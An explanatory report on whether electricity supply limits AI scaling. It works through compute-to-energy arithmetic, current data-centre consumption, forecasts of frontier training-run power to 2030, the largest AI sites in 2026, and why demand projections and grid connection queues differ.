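# Electricity as a limit on AI scaling, and what the end of population and industrial growth would change

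## The quantities involved and the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers that use a lot of electricity. Developers have improved AI largely by using more computation, and data centres, the buildings that house the computers, have become one of the faster-growing users of power. People often worry, or hope, that electricity will limit how far this can go. Those who worry usually assume that everyone else's demand for power will keep rising too. If world population stopped growing and countries finished industrialising, other users might leave more electricity for AI. But the world might also lose some of its ability to build power plants, or people might want a different amount of computing.

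### Compute, training and inference

Compute means the arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train or run an AI system, or the hardware that performs them. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. AI scaling means improving AI by using more compute.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses compute at two stages, training and inference. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training text well. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a recent frontier training run, one of the most compute-intensive of its time, takes around 10²⁶ operations. If every person on Earth did one operation per second, this would take about 400 million years. During inference, the finished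 model answers requests or carries out tasks. A chatbot's reply takes something like 10¹⁴ operations, a trillionth of the training run, but people ask for a great many replies.

Most of the electricity AI uses now probably goes to inference. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.31 terawatt-hours for training Grok 4, a large model from xAI. That is about 0.2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. This figure somewhat understates training's share, because developers use several times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

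### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A one-kilowatt heater uses one kilowatt-hour of energy in an hour. For whole industries, the convenient units are the gigawatt (GW), which is a million kilowatts, and the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year, and 1 TWh a year is an average power of about 0.114 GW.

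Average power is energy divided by time. Capacity is the most power that a facility can draw or a power plant can produce. The capacity factor is average power divided by capacity. A solar farm with a capacity of 1 GW and a capacity factor of 20% produces 0.2 GW on average, so matching a data centre that draws 1 GW around the clock takes five such farms, plus storage for the nights. News reports often give only "gigawatts", so it helps to check whether the figure is average power or capacity.

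### From a chip to a year's electricity

One identity underlies every estimate of AI's electricity use:

electricity used = operations performed × energy per operation

The last term is the energy intensity of compute, which has to include cooling and other overheads as well as the chip's own consumption. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic, use only about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI. Other server parts, networking, power conversion and cooling use the rest.

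Take an imaginary data centre with 100,000 chips. Suppose that each draws 1,000 watts and sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the chips | 100,000 × 1,000 W | 100 MW |
| Power of the whole site | 100 MW ÷ 0.40 | 250 MW |
| Energy in a year at full power | 250 MW × 8,760 hours | 2.19 TWh |
| Energy in a year at a 52% capacity factor | 2.19 TWh × 0.52 | 1.14 TWh |

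The 52% comes from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose estimates most of this debate relies on. It is the average for hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that companies such as Google and Amazon run. A site that spent most of its time on training might run well above that average.

The share of the 250 MW used for cooling depends on the building. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity entering the site divided by the electricity reaching the computing equipment. The IEA puts the 2025 average at 1.13 for hyperscale sites and 1.38 for all data centres. At a PUE of 1.13, cooling, power equipment and lighting would take about 29 MW of the 250, and at 1.38 about 69 MW.

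At the same imaginary site, each chip accounts for 2,500 watts of site power and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation takes 2.5 trillionths of a joule. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then needs 2.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 0.07 TWh. As a check, 100,000 chips would finish the run in a million seconds, just under 12 days, and 250 MW for 12 days is also about 0.07 TWh. The estimate for Grok 4 is between four and five times higher. A larger run or less efficient chips would account for the difference.

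Energy per operation depends on how a chip is used, though. At 2.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, a reply of 10¹⁴ operations should use about 0.07 watt-hours. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for a median text request to its Gemini model, according to Our World in Data. Part of the difference is probably that chips serving requests spend more of their time waiting for data, and they still draw power while waiting.

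The number of operations in inference is the number of tasks times the operations per task. Better software and smaller models reduce the operations per task, and better chips reduce the energy per operation. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Meanwhile, users have moved to more demanding tasks. A typical chatbot query takes about 0.3 watt-hours, but a job for an AI agent, which plans and carries out many steps by itself, can take around 50 watt-hours if the model also reasons at length.

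### What data centres use now

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, an average of about 55 GW. That is roughly as much as Germany generates, and about 1.5% of world generation in 2025, which Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* gives as 32,402 TWh. It is about 1.7% of world consumption, which Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) gives as 28,600 TWh. Consumption is lower than generation mainly because power plants use some electricity themselves and power lines lose more.

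Most of the 485 TWh had little to do with AI, because data centres also handle email, video, banking and other internet services. AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh, an average of 18 GW or 0.5% of world generation, although the distinction between these and other data centres is imprecise.

These are estimates, since companies disclose little. S&P Global, a data firm, estimates 788 TWh for the same year. Our World in Data traces up to two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P counts and the IEA leaves out. The remaining gap of 100 TWh or more probably reflects different methods. The total is therefore accurate to within perhaps 25%, which is enough for most of the questions that follow.

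Data centres' capacity is much larger than their average power. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 GW, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is more than twice the 55 GW average, but the two figures are compatible. The agency's slightly earlier estimate for 2025 was 114 GW with a capacity factor of 48%, which gives an average of 55 GW.

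Most of the gap arises because servers rarely run at full power. The IEA models a server's draw as its idle power plus a fraction of the difference between its idle and maximum power. That fraction is the share of the server's computing resources in use. A server that draws 300 watts idle and 1,000 at most, and is 40% busy, averages 580 watts. Growth adds to the gap between 55 and 120, because the larger figure includes machines installed too late to use much or any electricity in 2025.

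A third figure, the size of the grid connection, can be higher still. The IEA points out that operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first. One site can therefore have a connection of 300 MW, 200 MW of installed equipment and an average draw of 100 MW, and the press may report any of the three as its "power".

Capacity matters to a grid operator, who must be able to serve the peak, while average power matters for fuel, land and the number of power plants. The world generates about 3,700 GW on average, so comparing data centres' 120 GW of capacity with that figure would double their apparent share.

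Demand is also more geographically concentrated than the world average shows. About 80% of data-centre capacity is in China, the United States and the European Union, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. According to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, a conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, while a large AI site can have a capacity of 100 MW or more and use as much electricity as 100,000 households. A new site of that size adds substantially to local demand, whatever data centres' share of the world total.

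### Delay, cost and physical limits

People who call electricity a "bottleneck" for AI can mean at least three things.

- **A delay limit:** power arrives too late. In many places a new grid connection can take five to ten years, according to the IEA. The electricity may exist, or be easy to generate, and still not reach the site when the chips do.
- **A cost limit:** power is available but too expensive. A developer who cannot wait for the grid can build gas-fired generators on site. To make that supply reliable, the IEA calculates, the developer must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, so a 100 MW site would pay for 130 to 170 MW of plant.
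- **A physical limit:** no more power can be generated. For a single location such a ceiling is easy to find. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 GW, and Ostrovsky notes that a frontier training run could need 10 GW by 2030 on present trends. For the planet, it would mean running out of power sites, places with the land, energy source, permits and connections to generate power and use or export it.

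Electricity would have to become much more expensive before its cost limited AI scaling. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, which the IEA puts at five to ten times the cost per kilowatt of a nuclear plant. A company that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay much more for electricity. Developers could also get around the single-plant ceiling by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable and training one model across all of them.

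### The argument

The case for electricity as the limit on AI comes down to four premises.

1. AI progress needs more compute.
2. Compute grows faster than efficiency improves, so AI uses more and more electricity.
3. Earth cannot supply that electricity in time, or at a bearable price, or at all.
4. Other users compete for the same electricity.

The conclusion is that electricity will slow or stop AI scaling. The strength of that conclusion depends on which version of premise 3 is true. Delays in getting power slow AI progress and expensive power raises its cost, but only a physical limit on power caps it. Long queues for grid connections are evidence of delay, not evidence that Earth will run out of places to generate power.

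Recent figures support premise 2. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient each year while the power for frontier training runs has doubled annually, and the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. The physical version of premise 3 depends entirely on continued growth, since AI-focused sites now use half a percent of the world's electricity. Starting from 18 GW, fewer than eight doublings would reach the world's entire present generation.

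Premise 4 involves population and industry. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* attributes rising demand to industrial growth, household appliances, electric vehicles, air conditioning, heat pumps and data centres. World consumption grew by 3% in 2025, or about 830 TWh, and data centres accounted for some 70 TWh of that. More than nine-tenths of the growth came from other uses, much of it in emerging and developing economies, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* describes as the main sources of demand growth.

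Suppose this other growth stops. Population levels off and then shrinks if births stay below replacement fertility, about 2.1 per woman, and industrialisation ends once countries have built most of the factories, cities and roads they want. Premise 4 then looks weaker, because the power plants now built each year for other users could serve data centres instead. But the electricity that people already use would become available only if their consumption fell.

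The end of growth might strengthen premise 3, because the factories, construction crews and lenders that supply new power plants depend on steady orders, and an economy that has stopped expanding may have fewer orders and fewer workers. The first two premises could become stronger or weaker. A smaller population has fewer people to use AI and fewer engineers to make chips efficient, but a shortage of workers is also a reason to automate more work, which would raise the demand for compute. Whether the end of growth would loosen or tighten the electricity limit on AI depends on the size of these effects and on whether they arrive soon enough to matter to an industry that plans a few years ahead.

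## How much power continued AI scaling would take

The second premise of the argument, that compute grows faster than efficiency improves, is easy to turn into a forecast. Growth in power equals growth in training compute divided by the gains in energy efficiency and the growth in the length of training runs. Most published figures for AI's future power needs come from some version of this calculation, including the widely quoted 4 to 16 GW for a single training run in 2030. They describe how much power developers would need if the compute trend held, not how much anyone could supply.

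### From compute growth to power growth

Dividing a run's energy by its length gives its power. With efficiency expressed as operations per joule, that is:

power = operations ÷ (operations per joule × length of run)

Growth rates combine in the same way. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI wrote with the Electric Power Research Institute, a US non-profit, gives an example in which training compute grows fourfold a year, runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient:

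4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40) = 2.27

Power then grows about 2.3-fold a year. Direct estimates for the largest runs since 2018 give 2.2-fold, which is close given that the datasets differ. "Power" here means capacity, not average power.

| Quantity | Past growth per year | Growth assumed to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Energy efficiency of hardware | 1.26× to 1.40× | 1.33× to 1.52× |
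| Length of runs | 1.26× to 1.50× | 1.10× to 1.20× |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2× | 2.2× to 2.9× |

The compute figure may be a little low. Epoch AI now estimates that compute for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. In the example above, fivefold compute growth would raise power growth from 2.3-fold to 2.8-fold.

Many recent frontier training runs lasted about 100 days. If run length grew by 26% a year, it would reach 400 days in six years. But there is no point in a run longer than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, can finish on the same day with a better model. Competition probably sets the limit well below that. EPRI therefore expects run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. Developers who cannot train for longer need more chips running at once, which is the main reason the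 forecast has power growing faster than it did in the past.

The method treats the factors as independent, which is its weak point. If runs stop getting longer, developers might build bigger clusters, as the forecast assumes, or they might accept slower growth in compute. A breakthrough in chip efficiency could likewise lead to more compute rather than less power use, especially if power were the scarce input. EPRI acknowledges both problems, so it also gives a plain extrapolation of the past 2.2-fold growth, which falls at the bottom of the forecast range.

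### How fast chips become more efficient

Estimates of how quickly chips are becoming more energy-efficient depend on which chips are counted. Across 47 GPUs sold between 2010 and 2023, operations per joule rose by 26% a year. Across nine of the most widely used AI chips since 2019, they rose by 40% a year, though with so few chips the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Recent products also give different rates. Nvidia's B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation AI chip is 67% more efficient than its predecessor, which came out little more than a year earlier.

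EPRI uses the middle figure, 33% a year. Its higher figure of 52% also includes a one-off gain from training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers most developers had used. In theory, this switch doubles the operations per joule, which is equivalent to about 15% a year over five years.

Data from the largest AI data centres suggest that the higher estimates of chip progress are more accurate. Since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months, and the record for power capacity every ten. Computing capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, so computing per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 43% a year. This is a rough check, because the period is short and a handful of sites set the records.

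Savings outside the chip are smaller and will run out sooner. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, about 1,275 watts with its share of the server, and about 1,500 watts in a large cluster. Eliminating the server overhead would halve consumption, which equals two or three years of ordinary chip progress. Better cooling would save less, at most about 9% in Google's data centres. Large training runs achieve only 30% to 40% of their chips' theoretical speed, so better software could in principle raise output by a factor of 2.5 or so. However, EPRI found no clear trend of improvement.

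Chips themselves have more room to improve. By one estimate, the physical limits of present-day processor technology would allow efficiency to rise by another factor of 50 to 1,000, with a median of 200. Reaching even the low end would take ten years if efficiency improved by 50% a year, or fifteen at 30%. A hard limit is therefore unlikely to matter before 2030, although progress could slow long before reaching it. Progress has already slowed for computers in general, whose efficiency doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 and has doubled every 2.6 years since.

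### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI compared the power that AI training would need with the possible supply. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta had trained on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including overheads, the cluster needed 27 MW. A training run on trend for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so power would rise about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW.

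The supply estimate assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-equipped company held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run could use about 8 GW across many linked sites. The uncertainty range was wide, from 2 to 45 GW.

The study then put power beside three other possible constraints. Each row gives the largest run that the constraint would permit by 2030.

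| Constraint | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus of 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of AI chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency, the minimum time that a model's sequential steps take | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The researchers concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would probably be feasible by 2030. They expected power to be the first limit because it left the least room, with about 8 GW available and 6 GW needed. Chip supply was the next limit, with a central estimate of 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

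The finding that power would bind first was fairly mild, because the supply figure rested on utilities' and analysts' expectations of ordinary growth. According to the study, a developer who was willing to pay for new power stations and planned three to five years ahead could get much more. The infrastructure to power the chips would cost around 40% as much as the chips. The study therefore found a possible delay and a moderate cost, but no physical limit.

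Two of the study's assumptions now look wrong, in opposite directions. AI power capacity has grown far faster than the study assumed. It projected that North American capacity would rise from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, but worldwide capacity had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of that is in the United States. The study also assumed that a company would devote 80% of its capacity to a single training run, which looks high given what developers have since disclosed about how they use their chips.

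### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

A year later, the white paper with EPRI updated the requirement. Its researchers repeatedly drew random growth rates for compute, efficiency and run length from the ranges in the first table, and calculated the growth in power each time. The median was 2.6-fold a year, with 80% of results between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold. From a trend value of about 80 MW at the start of 2025, power would reach about 9.5 GW by the start of 2030 at the median rate, 4.1 GW at the lower rate and 16.4 GW at the higher one. The forecast for 2028 is 1 to 2 GW.

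The range is wide because small differences compound. Yet it leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is whether developers will keep increasing compute at anything like the past rate. The 3.6-fold to 4.9-fold range for compute reflects only how precisely researchers can measure the historical trend.

EPRI estimated that total AI power capacity in the United States would rise from about 5 GW in 2025 to over 50 GW by 2030, assuming the country holds half of a world total that grows from 10 GW to over 100 GW. Several methods gave similar results. Installed computing power had been growing 2.3-fold a year, which after efficiency gains meant electricity demand would grow 64% a year and reach 60 GW in the US by 2030. Continued 40% annual growth in large technology companies' capital spending implied 50 GW. Only a forecast with 5% annual growth in that spending gave a much lower figure, 30 GW.

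Newer estimates are higher. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centres in the US could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* raises its range of estimates for all US data centres by 60%.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the same 4 to 16 GW for the largest run in 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare. They judge that the power infrastructure now being built in the United States is probably enough for runs of around 10 GW, so energy shortages will probably not stop compute from scaling before the end of the decade. They reach a similar view on chips and treat future investment as a major unknown. Much of this rests on the same work by Epoch AI, so the report shows that a broad panel found that analysis credible but does not add an independent estimate.

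### The largest sites in late 2026

Construction gives a better test. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images, permits and company statements to rank sites by IT power, the capacity needed for computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overheads. In November 2026 the largest site was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. About four in five such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The overheads add perhaps a fifth, which brings New Carlisle to about 1.2 GW.

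That is ahead of the forecast. If power grew 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year from 80 MW, the largest run would need about 350 to 570 MW by November 2026, and any one of these three sites could supply that alone. The plans on EPRI's August 2025 list have also proved fairly accurate. OpenAI and its partner Oracle planned to have 1.2 GW at Abilene in 2026, and the site was close to that by November, including overheads.

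The next few years are less certain. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW in total, which is more than the 1 to 2 GW forecast for that year. But the largest site's power would then be doubling about every 16 months, compared with every ten months recently. At that pace, the largest site would have 6 or 7 GW at the start of 2030, in the lower half of the forecast range.

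A larger site could still appear, since the ranking covers only projects that have broken ground, and developers now turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years. Most sites that will matter in 2030 probably do not exist yet. A training run could also span several linked sites. The five largest planned campuses total 9.1 GW of IT power, enough for a 10 GW run once overheads are included, but they serve several competing companies.

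Whether any run has used a whole gigawatt is unknown. Poleg reported in *Frontier training power draw* in August 2026 that the largest publicly documented run still drew a little over 100 MW, but developers now disclose so little that the public record is a poor guide to their models. Colossus 2 was due to have computing capacity equal to 1.1 million H100s by mid-2026. As a rough estimate, that many H100s, each running at 35% of its theoretical 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, six or seven times as many as Grok 4 took. On the long-run trend, a frontier run would by now take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which the site could exceed with 8-bit arithmetic.

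### One run and the whole stock of chips

The largest training run determines how much electricity a developer needs in one place, or in a few places with fast links between them. AI's total demand on the world's electricity supply depends on the power used by all AI chips.

Chip sales implied about 30 GW of AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, including chips not yet in service. OpenAI, the best-documented developer, had 1.9 GW, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier and 0.2 GW the year before that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% of the AI computing in operation. The five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half of it. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image generators and scientific software.

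Final runs are also a small part of a single developer's total. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that final runs took less than a quarter of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. If those shares applied to OpenAI's 1.9 GW, final runs would average less than 0.25 GW over a year, though a run lasting three or four months could draw several times that.

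An AI industry that included a 10 GW training run would need far more than 10 GW. If final training runs used an eighth of a developer's compute on average, and the run drew 10 GW for a third of the year, the developer would need around 27 GW in total. Several competitors of similar size would bring the industry close to or beyond the 100 GW that EPRI thought plausible worldwide.

AI power capacity has also grown faster than EPRI assumed. EPRI started from 10 GW in early 2025, while the later estimate for the end of that year is 30 GW. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025. After efficiency gains, that accounts for about a doubling of electrical power, and different counting methods presumably explain the rest. From 30 GW, growth of only 35% a year would reach 100 GW by the end of 2029, and recent growth is well above that. The computing power of newly sold chips has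 risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a sixfold rise in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the electrical power that each year's new chips require still grows by nearly 80%.

### Inference and reinforcement learning

Until about 2024, developers improved language models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models shifted the balance toward inference and reinforcement learning. They use more compute in inference because they work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to good scores.

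Some observers expected this to stop training runs from growing. EPRI doubts it, arguing that reinforcement learning also improves with more compute and that a better-trained model makes every later answer cheaper or better. In a simple model of this trade-off, a developer does best by spending about equally on training and inference. OpenAI's even split in 2025 fits this result, although one company in one year is weak evidence.

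Demand has since shifted towards inference. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to process tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. Better systems meet part of the extra demand. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer hardware is better suited to running agents. Forecasts that convert chip sales directly into tasks would miss that gain.

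The shift from pretraining toward inference and reinforcement learning affects where electricity is needed more than whether demand grows. Pretraining needs a great many chips in constant communication, whereas separate inference requests can go to separate buildings, including smaller ones with spare power. Reinforcement learning lies somewhere between, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts, which different sites can do with less coordination. If inference and reinforcement learning keep taking a larger share of compute, a single 10 GW training run becomes less necessary for progress, and the industry's total power use matters more. That would ease the limits on individual sites but not do much about the limit on the world's overall supply.

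### A 10 GW run that doubles every year

Suppose that the largest run reaches 10 GW in 2030 and its power then doubles every year, slightly more slowly than in the past. The table also shows the cost of the data centres, assuming $45,000 per kilowatt, the middle of the IEA's range for advanced AI sites.

| Year | Power of the largest run | Cost of the data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 GW | $0.45 trillion |
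| 2032 | 40 GW | $1.8 trillion |
| 2034 | 160 GW | $7.2 trillion |
| 2036 | 640 GW | $29 trillion |
| 2038 | 2,560 GW | $115 trillion |
| 2039 | 5,120 GW | $230 trillion |

World electricity consumption now averages about 3,300 GW and generation about 3,700 GW. The run would pass both between 2038 and 2039, after eight to nine years. The starting point makes little difference, since starting from 4 GW would add a little over a year and starting from 16 GW would subtract a little under a year. Doubling the world's electricity supply in the meantime would delay the crossing by one year.

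The trend therefore cannot last through the 2030s, but a shortage of electricity will not necessarily end it. The projected cost becomes implausible much earlier than the power demand. All AI capital spending in 2026 is nearly $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. By 2034 the data centres for one run would cost over seven times as much, and the developer would have had to buy half of them in the preceding year. The 160 GW they would need is only about 4% of what the world's power plants now generate. These estimates keep the cost per kilowatt constant, a reasonable simplification because chip performance per dollar has improved at nearly the same rate as performance per watt.

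Chips could also end the trend early. In the 2024 study, the central estimate of the limit set by chip supply was 4.5 times the feasible run, a margin that fourfold annual growth would use up in about a year. So far the leading developers have grown faster than chip production by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry. Fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, according to Epoch AI's calculations, and only an economy that AI had already transformed could sustain that.

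More efficient chips are unlikely to keep compute growing at its past rate, although they could end the growth in power use. A 200-fold improvement in chip efficiency, the median estimate of what remains possible, would offset less than four years of compute growth at that rate. But if investors stopped increasing their spending, each year's money would buy about 30% more computing than the year before, on chips about 40% more efficient, so the new hardware would need slightly less power than the previous year's purchases.

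## Projections of data-centre electricity demand

Training trends show how much power AI developers would need if they kept scaling at the past rate, whereas energy forecasters try to predict how much electricity data centres will actually use. The main recent forecasts of worldwide data-centre use in 2030 range from about 950 TWh to more than 1,200 TWh, compared with 485 TWh in 2025. News reports often imply much higher figures, mainly because "demand" has several meanings.

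### What "demand" means

Energy forecasters usually use "demand" to mean the electricity data centres will use in a year, in terawatt-hours. Utilities often use it to mean the capacity customers have asked them to connect, in gigawatts. Economists use it to mean the amount buyers would take at a given price. These amounts can differ severalfold for the same country and year.

S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives US demand in 2025 as 64 GW, including cryptocurrency mining. That figure must measure capacity, because an average of 64 GW would come to 564 TWh a year, more than the IEA's estimate for the whole world. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and 22% more in 2025. The 2025 total is therefore about 234 TWh, or an average of 27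 GW. They work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory whose reports many grid planners rely on.

Their forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, an average of 74 GW. Data centres use only about half of their connection capacity on average, because operators keep spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Serving that load would therefore take about 148 GW of connections. Multiplying 148 GW by the hours in a year would give 1,300 TWh, twice the forecast. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecasts 565 TWh and 132 GW for the world in 2026. The 132 GW is peak capacity (Tom's Hardware, *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware*, 2026), about twice the average power.

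Demand at a given price is harder to observe than consumption. Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so developers would probably buy much more of it at today's prices if they could get it quickly. Gartner forecasts consumption of over 1,200 TWh in 2030 and adds that the grid will not be able to supply everything data-centre builders want. If both statements are right, demand at the going price will be higher than the consumption Gartner forecasts. A low forecast of consumption is therefore poor evidence that power is plentiful, since the forecaster may expect scarce power to limit consumption.

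### Connection requests

The most dramatic figures come from connection requests. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. If they were all built and drew 25 GW on average, they would use about 220 TWh a year, nearly half of the worldwide growth in data-centre demand that the IEA expects by 2030. Planned capacity also exceeds what the grid can serve at its peak in Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The IEA does not expect developers to build all of it.

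By August 2026, US developers had plans for about 180 GW of new gas-fired plants linked to data centres, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. That is more than the 120 GW of data-centre capacity that the IEA expects the whole world to add by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware.

Requests for grid connections exceed what gets built because filing a request costs little compared with a delay in getting power. Suppose a company wants a 300 MW connection for a data centre that will draw only 100 MW on average. It does not know which utility will be quickest, so it sends the same request to three. A landowner without a tenant requests another 300 MW, hoping to sell the land together with its place in the queue. The requests total 1,200 MW, twelve times the average power that anyone expects to use.

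Duplicate requests for grid connections are hard to count because utilities usually keep applications confidential. But developers request less capacity when they have to pay for it. In 2025 AEP Ohio, a US utility, began requiring large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. Its outstanding requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

A long queue for grid connections shows that many developers want power in a region, and some of them will build. But the queue's length is a poor predictor of how much electricity they will use, or when.

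### Counting servers

The most careful forecasts start from the equipment that data centres buy. Smith and colleagues build their US estimate in five steps.

1. They take past and forecast shipments from market analysts. Shipments of AI chips rise from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.
2. They divide the chips among servers of different sizes. This gives 1.5 million new servers with AI chips in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030.
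3. They assume that these servers last five years on average, which gives the number in use. By 2030 the US has nearly 19 million AI servers and 29.6 million conventional ones.
4. They estimate each server's average power from its maximum power, its power when idle and how busy it is.
5. They add storage and networking equipment, then multiply by power usage effectiveness to include cooling and other overheads.

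The fourth step makes a large difference. A server with a maximum power of 10 kW might draw 8 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle. If it spends 80% of its time on training and is otherwise idle, it averages 6.8 kW. A server that answers users' requests needs enough capacity for the busiest hour, so it may be busy only 20% of the time and average 3.2 kW. If it were busy 30% of the time and drew 3 kW when idle, it would average 4.5 kW, about 40% more.

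Nobody outside the industry has good measurements of how busy these servers are. In their 2024 report, the Berkeley Lab researchers assumed 40% utilization for inference, but they now assume it will reach only 20% by 2030 because several industry experts told them 40% was too high. Some experts suggested that idle servers in commercial use could draw 50% of their maximum power, while a hardware architect at a large chip company supported the original assumption of 20%.

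The central estimate of 649 TWh is 11.8% of forecast US electricity use in 2030. It falls to 578 TWh if AI-chip shipments are 15% lower than expected, or to 590 TWh if AI servers last four years instead of five. Higher idle power and busier inference servers raise it to 782 TWh, the largest change from any single scenario. Setting every uncertain assumption to its lowest or highest value gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity. That range covers uncertainty about the equipment, but not a financial crash, a technical breakthrough or a shortage of grid power.

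This method typically errs by counting chips that have been sold, or are forecast to be sold, as chips that are running. Orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so forecasts of shipments in 2030 are largely guesswork. The analysts who supply the data have cut their forecasts of 2030 chip shipments by as much as half while raising their forecasts of chip revenue, because manufacturers are selling fewer but larger and more powerful chips. A forecaster who updated the number of chips but not the power each one draws would get electricity demand wrong. The data also assign every custom AI chip to the United States, although Google, for one, runs some of its chips abroad.

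In 2025 the IEA forecast that US data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than Berkeley Lab's new figure, although the two teams used much the same method. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments.

### Adding up projects

Another approach is to list data centres that are operating, under construction or announced, then estimate how many will open and how much power they will draw. EPRI does this state by state. In its 2026 scenarios, data centres use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, or roughly 390 to 800 TWh.

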